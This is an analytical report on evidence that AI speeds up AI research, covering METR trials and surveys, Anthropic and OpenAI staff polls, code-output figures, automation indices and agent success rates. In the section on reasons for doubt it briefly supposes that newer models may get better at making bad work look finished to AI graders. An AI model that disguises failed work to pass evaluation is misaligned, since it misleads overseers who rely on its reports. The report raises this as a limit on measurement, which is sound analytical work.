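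Judgment, which METR's original tasks hardly tested, may explain part of the remaining difference. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

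### How long horizons can coexist with small speedups

In early 2025, the best models could do tasks that take a person an hour or more, yet AI slowed down the experienced developers in METR's first trial. The developers' prior knowledge explains much of this apparent contradiction.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a horizon of about an hour of contractor time. If the 5-to-18-fold difference applies, that is 3 to 12 minutes for someone who knows the project. The developers had expected their tasks to take almost two hours on average without AI, so Claude could do only small pieces of a typical task alone. The developers had to give it those pieces and check the results.

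By the same conversion, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon equals 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. If so, the best models would have begun completing whole tasks like those in the trial only around early 2026. That fits METR's belief that developers were likely faster with AI by then. But the conversion is based on a few of METR's own tasks, so it may not hold for other projects.

Even when a model's horizon matches the task, its user may not save much time. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, and using AI requires 20 minutes of writing instructions and checking the result. If the AI fails, she does the whole task herself. Her average time with AI is:

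20 + (1 − chance of success) × 60 minutes

At a 50% success rate, she averages 50 minutes, a task speedup of 1.2x. If instructions and checking took 35 minutes instead of 20, she would average 65 minutes, and AI would slow her down. With the original 20 minutes, the speedup is 1.9x at an 80% success rate and 2.6x at 95%. Even an AI that never failed would give a speedup of only 3x if she kept checking its work.

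The example is too pessimistic if a failed attempt still contains useful code, or if she can do something else while the AI works. It is too optimistic if she misses a mistake that causes trouble later. Speedups can also be larger than horizons suggest. A developer might break a long project into ten-minute pieces that AI nearly always gets right, and save a lot of time with a model that couldn't do the project alone.

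So AI may speed up research a little or a lot whether its time horizon is long or short. The horizon is more directly relevant to full automation, because AI would have to carry out long projects without help.

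## Surveys of researchers and engineers

Time horizons describe AI working alone. Several groups have surveyed people to learn how much AI helps them across their whole job, including the parts no trial has timed. In one of the most detailed surveys, from early 2026, technical workers said AI made them about three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains, but much less is public about the questions they were asked. People are bad at judging their own speed, so these estimates should be discounted heavily. The rise in reported gains over time is easier to believe, though nobody knows how fast the real gains are growing.

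### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It recruited them mainly through the code-sharing site GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200. Respondents had 12 years of programming experience on average but seven months with coding agents, and half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent.

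The sample for METR's survey was far from random. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while its own staff and their contacts were much more likely to respond. People who finish a long survey about AI may also have unusual views on it.

METR asked one question about speed, meaning how long the respondent's tasks would have taken without AI. It asked three others about value, which it defined as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Respondents were asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. They were also asked how many equally skilled copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

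The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027.

METR found a meaningful discrepancy between answers to the months question and the fraction question, which should have given about the same result. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work would have produced half the value in one month, and both answers mean 2x. METR also expected higher answers to the copies question, because several people lose time coordinating, but it didn't clearly find this.

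Since the same people answered all three questions, the spread from 1.4x to 2x probably comes mostly from the wording. By Greenblatt's rule, a researcher uplift of 1.4x gives a research acceleration of 1.2x, and an uplift of 2x gives 1.5x. So even if respondents judge their own uplift accurately, the survey doesn't establish whether AI speeds up research by 20% or 50%.

### Why people report more speed than value

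METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose she spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on it, and AI helps with nothing else. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 36 + (4 × 30) = 156 hours, so the speedup is 3.9x.

But she would never have spent 120 hours on a website. Without AI, she would have spent those 4 hours on her ordinary work. If the website is worth as much to her as 8 hours of ordinary work, her week is now worth 44 hours instead of 40, and her value uplift is 1.1x.

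The gain in value can also exceed the gain in speed, because AI sometimes makes a valuable project possible that the person couldn't have attempted before, and a question about speed doesn't capture this well. METR still expected the speed estimates to be higher, and was surprised only that the gap between 3x for speed and 1.4–2x for value wasn't larger. The gap may be smaller than expected because people find value hard to estimate and fall back on how much faster they feel, in which case the value answers are too high as well.

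METR (2026) estimated from transcripts of coding agent sessions that seven of its technical staff were 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks for which they used Claude Code in January 2026. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain from AI, since someone who does certain tasks ten times faster probably isn't creating ten times as much value.

### Checks on the answers

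METR scored each response for contradictions and removed the 10 worst of 359. By far the most common problem was an impossible division of working time, with shares adding up to at least 150%. Only about a third of respondents had no problems. Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated, which suggests that people weren't answering at random. But someone who consistently overestimates AI would also pass these checks, and respondents may have noticed that the questions overlapped and made their answers consistent.

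METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group in the survey. They know better than most that developers have misjudged AI's effect on their work, and METR leans weakly towards the view that this made their answers more accurate. If so, most other respondents' answers are too high. But METR's staff may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

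METR also looked at the seven people who claimed a gain of 10x or more on at least two value questions, and could not confirm any of their claims. It could examine public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that METR doubted current agents have. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. Extreme answers are the most likely to be mistaken, so the typical respondent may be more accurate.

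Another check was to ask respondents what share of their salary they would give up to keep access to AI for one month. The median answer was 29%. If people earned exactly what their work was worth, this would imply an uplift of 1 / (1 − 0.29), or 1.4x, which is at the bottom of the range from the value questions.

METR rightly considers this weak evidence. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate salaries from each person's employer and location, and by those estimates some respondents' answers implied they would give up more than their entire pay. Employers also receive most of the benefit when their staff produce more, so a worker could value AI at far less than it is worth to the company. Nor did anyone have to pay the amount they stated. The developers who turned down METR's (2026) second trial did give up real money, but some of them may just dislike working without AI.

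### Anthropic's staff polls

Anthropic has published polls of its staff in the system cards for its models. According to METR, the polls for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview was a Slack poll of 130 people. For Opus 4.6, *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes estimates of productivity uplift from 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x), with a mean of 152% (2.5x) and a median of 100% (2x). For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a wide range of answers with a geometric mean of about 4x.

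| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2026 | 349 | Speed | 3x (median) |
| METR, early 2026 | 349 | Value, asked in three ways | 1.4x to 2x (medians) |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | 16 | Productivity uplift | 2x (median), 2.5x (mean) |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | About 130 | Productivity uplift compared with no AI | 4x (geometric mean) |

The 4x figure compares working with Mythos Preview to working without AI, so it doesn't mean that people were four times as productive as they were with Opus 4.6. A geometric mean can't be higher than an ordinary mean of the same answers, so if the two polls were comparable, reported uplift rose by a factor of at least 1.6 between the models. But the second poll included many more people, and the first had only 16 answers, so a few enthusiasts could have moved its mean a lot.

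A bigger difficulty is that "productivity uplift" is ambiguous. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, distinguishes four meanings. It could mean that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, or as useful as having four times as many staff, which would help much less. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean the share of the work that AI does. METR's months question is close to the first meaning, its copies question to the second, and its speed question to the third.

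METR guesses that Anthropic's staff answer in the third sense, which includes the extra tasks they take on because AI makes them easy. If so, their 4x should be compared with the 3x for speed in METR's survey, and is only slightly higher. Greenblatt guessed that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times as fast for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in those numbers, but thought that well-informed employees would also put the gain closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

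Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview gives another reason for caution. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different from what they had thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had overlooked.

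Anthropic also asked whether its models could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The wording may have pushed answers down. Anthropic began the Opus 4.6 survey by telling the 16 respondents that it would use the survey as a main input in deciding whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The most sceptical answer available was a chance below 50%, so the survey couldn't distinguish people who thought replacement was nearly impossible from those who thought it almost as likely as not.

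Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the people whose answers suggested less risk. In the end, 15 put the chance below 50%, and one never answered directly. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the overall risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of those conversations.

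One of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would have fallen if it had talked to the respondents again, but this time it didn't. Staff said the model's weaknesses included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking its own work.

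The initial answers about replacement were similar for the two models, at 5 of 16 and 5 of 18, even though the typical uplift answer was much higher for Mythos Preview. The samples are tiny and the questions may have differed, but this is what one would expect if AI were getting better at helping people without getting much closer to replacing them. Anthropic published an extended survey on Mythos Preview with Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the Opus 4.7 system card, reports that most respondents still didn't expect a full replacement within three months, but were split almost evenly on ambiguous week-long tasks.

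### Discounting the level and keeping the trend

The best reason to discount self-reports is METR's 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that has run both a survey and an experiment on the same people with the same measure. Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments. But most of the relevant experiments used AI from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys came later, so some of the gap must come from real improvement in the models.

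If people always overstated AI's effect by the same factor, the trend in their answers would be right even though the level was wrong. Developers in the 2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing METR's survey answers by that factor gives 0.87x for March 2025, close to the 0.84x that the trial measured at the time, and 1.3x for March 2026. With or without this correction, the speed multiplier grew by about half in a year.

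The factor may not stay the same. Respondents gave the 1.3x for 2025 from memory a year later, and knowing how much the models had improved may have made the earlier ones seem worse than they had at the time. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* relies on similar recall, with staff estimating what share of their work involved AI twelve months earlier. Anthropic's system-card polls were taken on different dates, but the respondents also changed. People also find it harder to imagine working without AI the longer they have used it, so the error could well be growing.

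The upward trend in survey answers is believable because other evidence agrees with it. Between METR's two trials, the measured effect of AI moved from a slowdown towards a speedup, and models can now complete much longer tasks alone. Typical answers at Anthropic rose from 2.5x for Opus 4.6 to about 4x for Mythos Preview, but the true uplift may not have risen by the same factor.

Two rough but plausible corrections to the 4x figure for Mythos Preview would together remove most of the apparent research acceleration. In METR's survey, speed answers were 1.5 to 2.1 times as high as value answers. If the 4x is a speed figure, dividing it by the same amount gives a value uplift of 1.9x to 2.7x. Dividing again by 1.5 for overestimation gives 1.2x to 1.8x, a range that includes Greenblatt's guess. By his rule, research would then accelerate by only 1.1x to 1.4x, compared with 2.15x if the 4x were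 a true researcher uplift. Neither correction comes from Anthropic's staff, so the result is only an illustration.

### Asking better questions

METR mainly advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to define value carefully. It also suggests asking managers, or researchers who study productivity, how much more valuable AI has made employees' work. They are closer to decisions about whether AI tools are worth their cost, and METR expects them to be less biased than people judging their own work. That seems sensible, but a manager who judges a team by how much code it produces would also confuse speed with value.

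Greenblatt agrees that companies should run better surveys. METR stresses a large enough sample, while Greenblatt cares less about an unbiased sample than about finding employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and have thought about it in detail. A survey could do both by asking everyone the same precise question and reporting separately on those who can explain what it means. Greenblatt would also prefer an outside group to run the survey, which would reduce the pressure on staff to give the answer their employer wants.

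METR recommends wording the question about replacement neutrally and letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an option for a chance below 1%. It also wants to ask the same people its own questions again in later years. Their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 could then be compared with what they report at that time.

The most informative change would be to attach real consequences to the price respondents put on giving up AI. METR suggests taking away some respondents' access for a month with a certain probability, and asking employers to name a price as well. An AI company's price for losing its tools for a month would reflect the gain to the whole organisation. Individual researchers' answers don't measure that gain, because a researcher may be twice as productive while her project waits for the same scarce chips.

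## AI companies' records of code and research work done by AI

AI companies' records of code and research work don't depend on how fast people feel they are working, as survey answers do. By Anthropic's count, its engineers each added eight times as much code to the company's systems in spring 2026 as in 2024, and by August Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research and development. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October. AI clearly does a large and growing part of the work at both companies. But estimating an uplift from these records requires several assumptions, and reasonable ones give estimates from about 1.3x to 3x.

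### The share of code that AI writes

Google announced in October 2024 that AI generated more than 25% of its new code, and it has since reported 50% and then 75%. The share rose faster at Anthropic, which puts it in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, and at more than 80% in May 2026.

Companies define AI-written code differently. Google counts code that AI generates and an engineer reviews and accepts. Anthropic's 80% is the share of lines merged into its production code that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code. People didn't write all of the remaining 20% by hand, because Anthropic's tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other software generates some code automatically.

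Even when measured perfectly, the share of code written by AI is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up work. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 80 of them and she spends the time she saves on checking, AI's share is 80% and her output hasn't changed. If she still writes her 100 lines and AI adds another 400, the share is again 80%, but her output is five times as high. The speedup also depends on the kind of help. A tool that completes lines she had already planned saves her little more than typing, while an agent that writes a whole program from a description also saves her much of the thinking.

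The share also becomes less informative as it rises. When it goes from 75% to 99%, an increase of about a third, the number of lines AI writes for each line written by people goes from 3 to 99. So the amount of code is a better guide than the share, though it has problems too.

### Eight times as much code

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of only suggesting it, and reached eight times its 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Most of the rise came in 2026. Kwa puts the amount at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

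Claude's true share of the code merged at Anthropic is probably well above 80%, unless other software generates most of the rest. By Anthropic's figures, engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, and a fifth of it is not traceable to Claude. That fifth alone would be 1.6 times everything they used to merge, and engineers with agents are unlikely to be typing more code than before. One employee said in an internal discussion that they hadn't written any code for about five months.

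Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, so staff have no obvious reason to inflate the count. Kwa tried to estimate the true gain.

He starts by assuming that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps them only with code, and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. The square-root rule then gives a researcher uplift of √8, or about 2.8x.

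That rule assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. If they do, AI must have made them eight times faster at it, because the amount of code equals coding speed multiplied by coding time. But they could also have reached the same amount with a bigger speedup and less time, or a smaller speedup and more time. Which of these happened depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Kwa calculated what each value of σ would imply:

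| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup needed for 8x the code | Share of week spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes from row to row. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers must have become extremely fast at coding to write so much of it in a small part of the week, and they gain from having the rest of the week for other work. A modest speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise if code is a good replacement, because researchers now code nearly all the time. Knowing only that coding is ten times faster left the uplift anywhere from 1.8x to 5.5x. The amount of code is more informative because it already reflects how people chose to spend their time.

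This stability is partly luck. Kwa shows that for values of σ near 1,

change in ln(uplift) ≈ β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

where M is the growth in code and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. The square bracket is zero when M is e², about 7.4, and the observed 8 happens to be very close to that. If code output grew to 30 times its old level, the same model would give an uplift of 3.5x at σ = 0.5 and 8.5x at σ = 2. The method will therefore become less useful if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

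The assumption about coding time matters more. If researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, the exponent would be 0.3 instead of the square root's 0.5, and the result would be 8 to the power of 0.3, or 1.9x. If they spent 70%, the result would be 4.3x.

### Long-winded and barely useful code

A new line of code may also be worth less than an old one, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa allows for this by using a much smaller speedup for the second kind (in one case 2.1x, compared with 9.4x for routine code). This lowers the uplift to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

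AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 1.22 to 2.57 times. If Claude also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's uplift drops to between 1.8x and 2.1x.

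Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and he says newer models aren't much wordier than earlier ones. If so, the later rise from 2.5 to 8 times the old level must come mostly from additional code. Even if the earlier rise came entirely from wordier code, the later one would give an uplift of about 1.8x by the square-root rule.

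Some of the additional code does little for research. Kwa says that people at METR have had AI redo a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand. Anthropic describes a more useful case, in which Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were plainly valuable, but apparently not worth four years of an engineer's time, or the company could have assigned one to them earlier.

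After allowing for all this, his central guess is that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5x, which would speed up research about 1.7 times by Greenblatt's rule. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He thinks the uplift would be below 2x only if padding, useless code or people coding for fun had very large effects. But by the square-root rule, the uplift is below 2x if useful code has grown less than fourfold. The central estimate for padding alone brings growth down almost to that level, and it would fall below fourfold if another tenth of the code were worthless.

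By contrast, Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code lowers his estimate. If AI also made everything else 1.3 times faster, his 2.8x would become 3.2x. On balance, an uplift near 2x seems at least as likely as 2.5x, partly because of what has happened when other software developers wrote more code.

### More code, few more products

MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A July study by He and colleagues also found that the amount of code rose far more than the number of finished products.

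Kwa's square-root rule would predict a larger rise in releases than the study found. A 180% rise means 2.8 times as much coding, which under the rule would give 1.7 times the output, but releases reached only 1.3 times their old level. If research at Anthropic responded to code as weakly as releases did, eight times the code would give an uplift of about 1.7x. The comparison is rough because 180% is the largest effect the study found and releases may lag the code by some months.

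Research code may also turn into results more easily than product code does. A script for one experiment is finished once the researcher has an answer, and it needs no packaging, documentation or customers. But at Anthropic too, finished work isn't increasing as fast as code. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. It has responded by having a Claude model check every proposed change. A test on past incidents at claude.ai found that this model would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them.

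Code output has also risen sharply outside AI companies. Programmers recorded roughly a billion changes on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were on pace for about 14 billion a year. The output of useful software probably hasn't grown 14-fold.

### How Anthropic measures the work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a direct measure of the share of its research and development done by AI. The company calls the index a prototype. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it with figures on how the company oversees its agents and divides its computing power.

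The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would have to find the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

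Anthropic rated its work by examining internal records such as Slack messages. It found that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) explains that more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

If an engineer tells Claude to find out why training runs keep crashing, then reads its explanation and approves the repair, she would be supervising work that Claude leads. She still chose the problem and judged the repair good enough. If she had also chosen each test for Claude to run, the job would look more like collaboration. The boundary between these two levels is blurry, and a small change in how a rater applies it could reclassify a lot of work.

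The 26% of work that Claude leads is compatible with very different overall speedups. Suppose the index measures shares of the time the work would have taken without AI, people need a tenth of that time for the work Claude leads, and AI saves no time on the 10% of work below AL3. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup is then 1.3x if close collaboration on the remaining 64% saves no time, and 2.2x if it makes that work twice as fast. Most of Anthropic's gain could therefore come from work that Claude doesn't lead.

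The share could also rise without AI replacing any human work. If staff kept doing the same work as before and Claude led 35 extra tasks for every 100 of theirs, Claude would lead 26% of all tasks. The extra tasks would most likely be ones that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Anthropic's index would be easier to interpret if it tracked a fixed list of jobs that the company needed done in February and still needs done now.

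*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this trend, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes near full automation by the end of that year. The growth from under 1% to 26% in six months makes the mid-2027 prediction believable. Near-full automation doesn't follow from it, because leading every task under supervision would still be AL4. Full automation requires AL5, and Anthropic has so far recorded nothing at that level.

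### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI looks at whether agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. It published a first account, *Research acceleration*, on September 6, 2026, and a second on November 18 under the same main title. The second is the source of the success rates on real research tasks mentioned earlier. Between March and October, those rates doubled to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and rose to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

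Success depends heavily on the type of work:

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

iXBT reports the figures for technical questions and for training environments. Across broader categories, agents managed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of building research infrastructure between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They do best at watching and explaining things, and worst at building systems that other work depends on.

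This pattern makes the rise since March harder to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on everything else, but monitoring grew from none of their work to 39% of it, their overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the models. The real shift was almost certainly smaller, but it may well have been in that direction. OpenAI's September account shows that researchers' use of agents for technical help and monitoring grew notably between January and August, and agents succeed more often at those two kinds of work than at any other in the table.

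But researchers also began to give agents longer and more complex jobs, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Sorting tasks by length removes some of that effect, though a four-hour task in October may still have been harder than a four-hour task in March. The models very probably did improve, since they did much better on METR's fixed tasks over the same period, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the doubling is due to that improvement.

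The September account also counted tasks as successful when a researcher had to step in, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months. In the same document, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Given the 35% success rate in October on tasks of less than a day, "can carry out" must mean that the system sometimes succeeds, often with help. "Intern" may be a fair description of such a system, but the claim is much weaker than it first appears.

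### What OpenAI's researchers would give up for agents

OpenAI's staff use agents heavily. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's daily use would have cost more than $600 in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. For the heaviest-using tenth, it rose from at least $7,000 a day to at least $23,000 over the same period. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some managers and people who build infrastructure.

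These amounts overstate what agents cost OpenAI, since it doesn't pay its own list prices. They also measure the inputs to research rather than its results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* mentions a 124-fold rise in output for the typical research employee since December. This presumably refers to the volume of text and code that agents produced, and nobody at OpenAI claims that the amount of research has risen that much.

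Agent working time has the same limitation, because several agents trying the same fix in parallel would log many hours and perhaps produce one useful result. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that people worked, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) gives 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day for October. By then, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest times, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

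OpenAI got a better indication of value by asking 101 staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, a question similar to the one METR had asked about salaries. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

These answers imply a fairly modest uplift. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, agents make each person's work worth about 1.7 times as much. For the other trade, losing 30% of computing power would cut the pace of research to 85% under Greenblatt's rule. Agents that offset that loss would speed up research by 1.17x, which requires a researcher uplift of only 1.3x. Both uplifts are well below Kwa's 2.5x for Anthropic.

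The staff's answers may be too low if they imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none. A team might also get through just three months with fewer people by postponing work, which would make agents look more valuable than they are. Like the respondents to METR's salary question, the staff did not have to make the trade.

OpenAI also asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its newest internal model, or with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. All but one chose the newest model. In the answer about headcount, agents are worth about two-thirds of an extra colleague per person. The two results are consistent if the average colleague on a research team is worth considerably more than a mid-career engineer.

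### Who had the ideas

OpenAI's November account also covers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, Infobae reports. AI helped the researchers put those ideas into practice. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

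Pretraining researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. But researchers who worked on later training stages and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named, for both models.

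This evidence is a handful of recollections, and credit is hard to divide in a conversation. People might forget where a suggestion came from or be reluctant to credit a machine. But the recollections are about models that OpenAI released, which makes them better evidence about research judgment than most benchmarks. Over about two months, in one area of the work, AI went from having no part in the central ideas to having some part.

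Staff still believe they are better than AI at choosing what to try and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people must check closely before building on it. One pretraining researcher agreed that people were better at picking ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

OpenAI's usage records also suggest that people make the high-level decisions. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction. This measure exaggerates the difference between planning and the other phases, because OpenAI counted the text that agents produced, and a decision to drop a project takes fewer words than the code for it.

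### Reasons for doubt

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to measure, measured it themselves and decided what to publish, so a company whose numbers had stopped improving could stop releasing them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

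AI models also did much of the grading. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A grader that reads only the record of a session may pass work that a researcher later throws away. The trend is still right if this mistake stays equally common, but it is too steep if newer models are better at making bad work look finished.

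The success rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report for their agents depend heavily on how each company measures success. Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether its coding agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. By that measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. One such task took Claude about two hours and would have taken a person two or three days. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents had a success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Claude is unlikely to have been that far ahead five months earlier, so the companies are probably counting different things.

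Both companies sell the models they are describing, and a model that does a quarter of its maker's research is an attractive product, so they have a reason to report large numbers. But evidence of rapid automation makes regulation more likely, and both companies have safety rules that depend on how capable their models are, which gives them reasons to report smaller ones. Anthropic has also argued that the world should have the option of slowing AI development, and large numbers strengthen that case. Judging which motive is strongest would take detailed knowledge of each company.

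### Reasons to take the figures seriously

The companies have published many unflattering details. OpenAI reported a 25% success rate on an important kind of engineering, frequent human interventions, and its own researchers' complaints about AI slop. Anthropic called its most quotable number an overstatement. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left these out, although admitting small faults can also make its other claims more convincing.

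Some of the evidence records people's actions rather than their judgments. At OpenAI, researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that has taken over the questions. Teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them. These declines suggest that researchers found help elsewhere. The number of experiments per active experimenter was also higher in August than in any month since records began in January 2025, though available computing power grew too.

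Agents also run on chips that researchers could otherwise use for experiments. So many researchers probably wouldn't keep increasing their use of agents for months if they got little out of it, though a company could waste some chips out of enthusiasm.

More outside checking would help. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access to its internal data so they can monitor measures like the automation index. METR had an early version of this access in autumn 2026, although Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence to avoid helping competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labor. That share can be calculated from a company's accounts, without an AI model grading anything. But it would also rise whenever the company bought more chips for training, so the accounts would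 have to separate the computing power used to run agents from that used to run experiments.

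## Whether AI models are now improving faster

After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did in the year and a half before. METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the extra speed. No other evidence comes as close to measuring research acceleration, but the estimate covers only one company, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it. Epoch AI's public index shows no such change over the same period. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

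### Measuring models instead of researchers

Trials, surveys and company records measure the work that goes into AI research. Estimating the pace of AI progress from these measurements requires exponents and elasticities that nobody knows well. Measuring how fast models improve avoids that estimate. If AI speeds up research, models should improve faster than growth in computing power and staff can explain.

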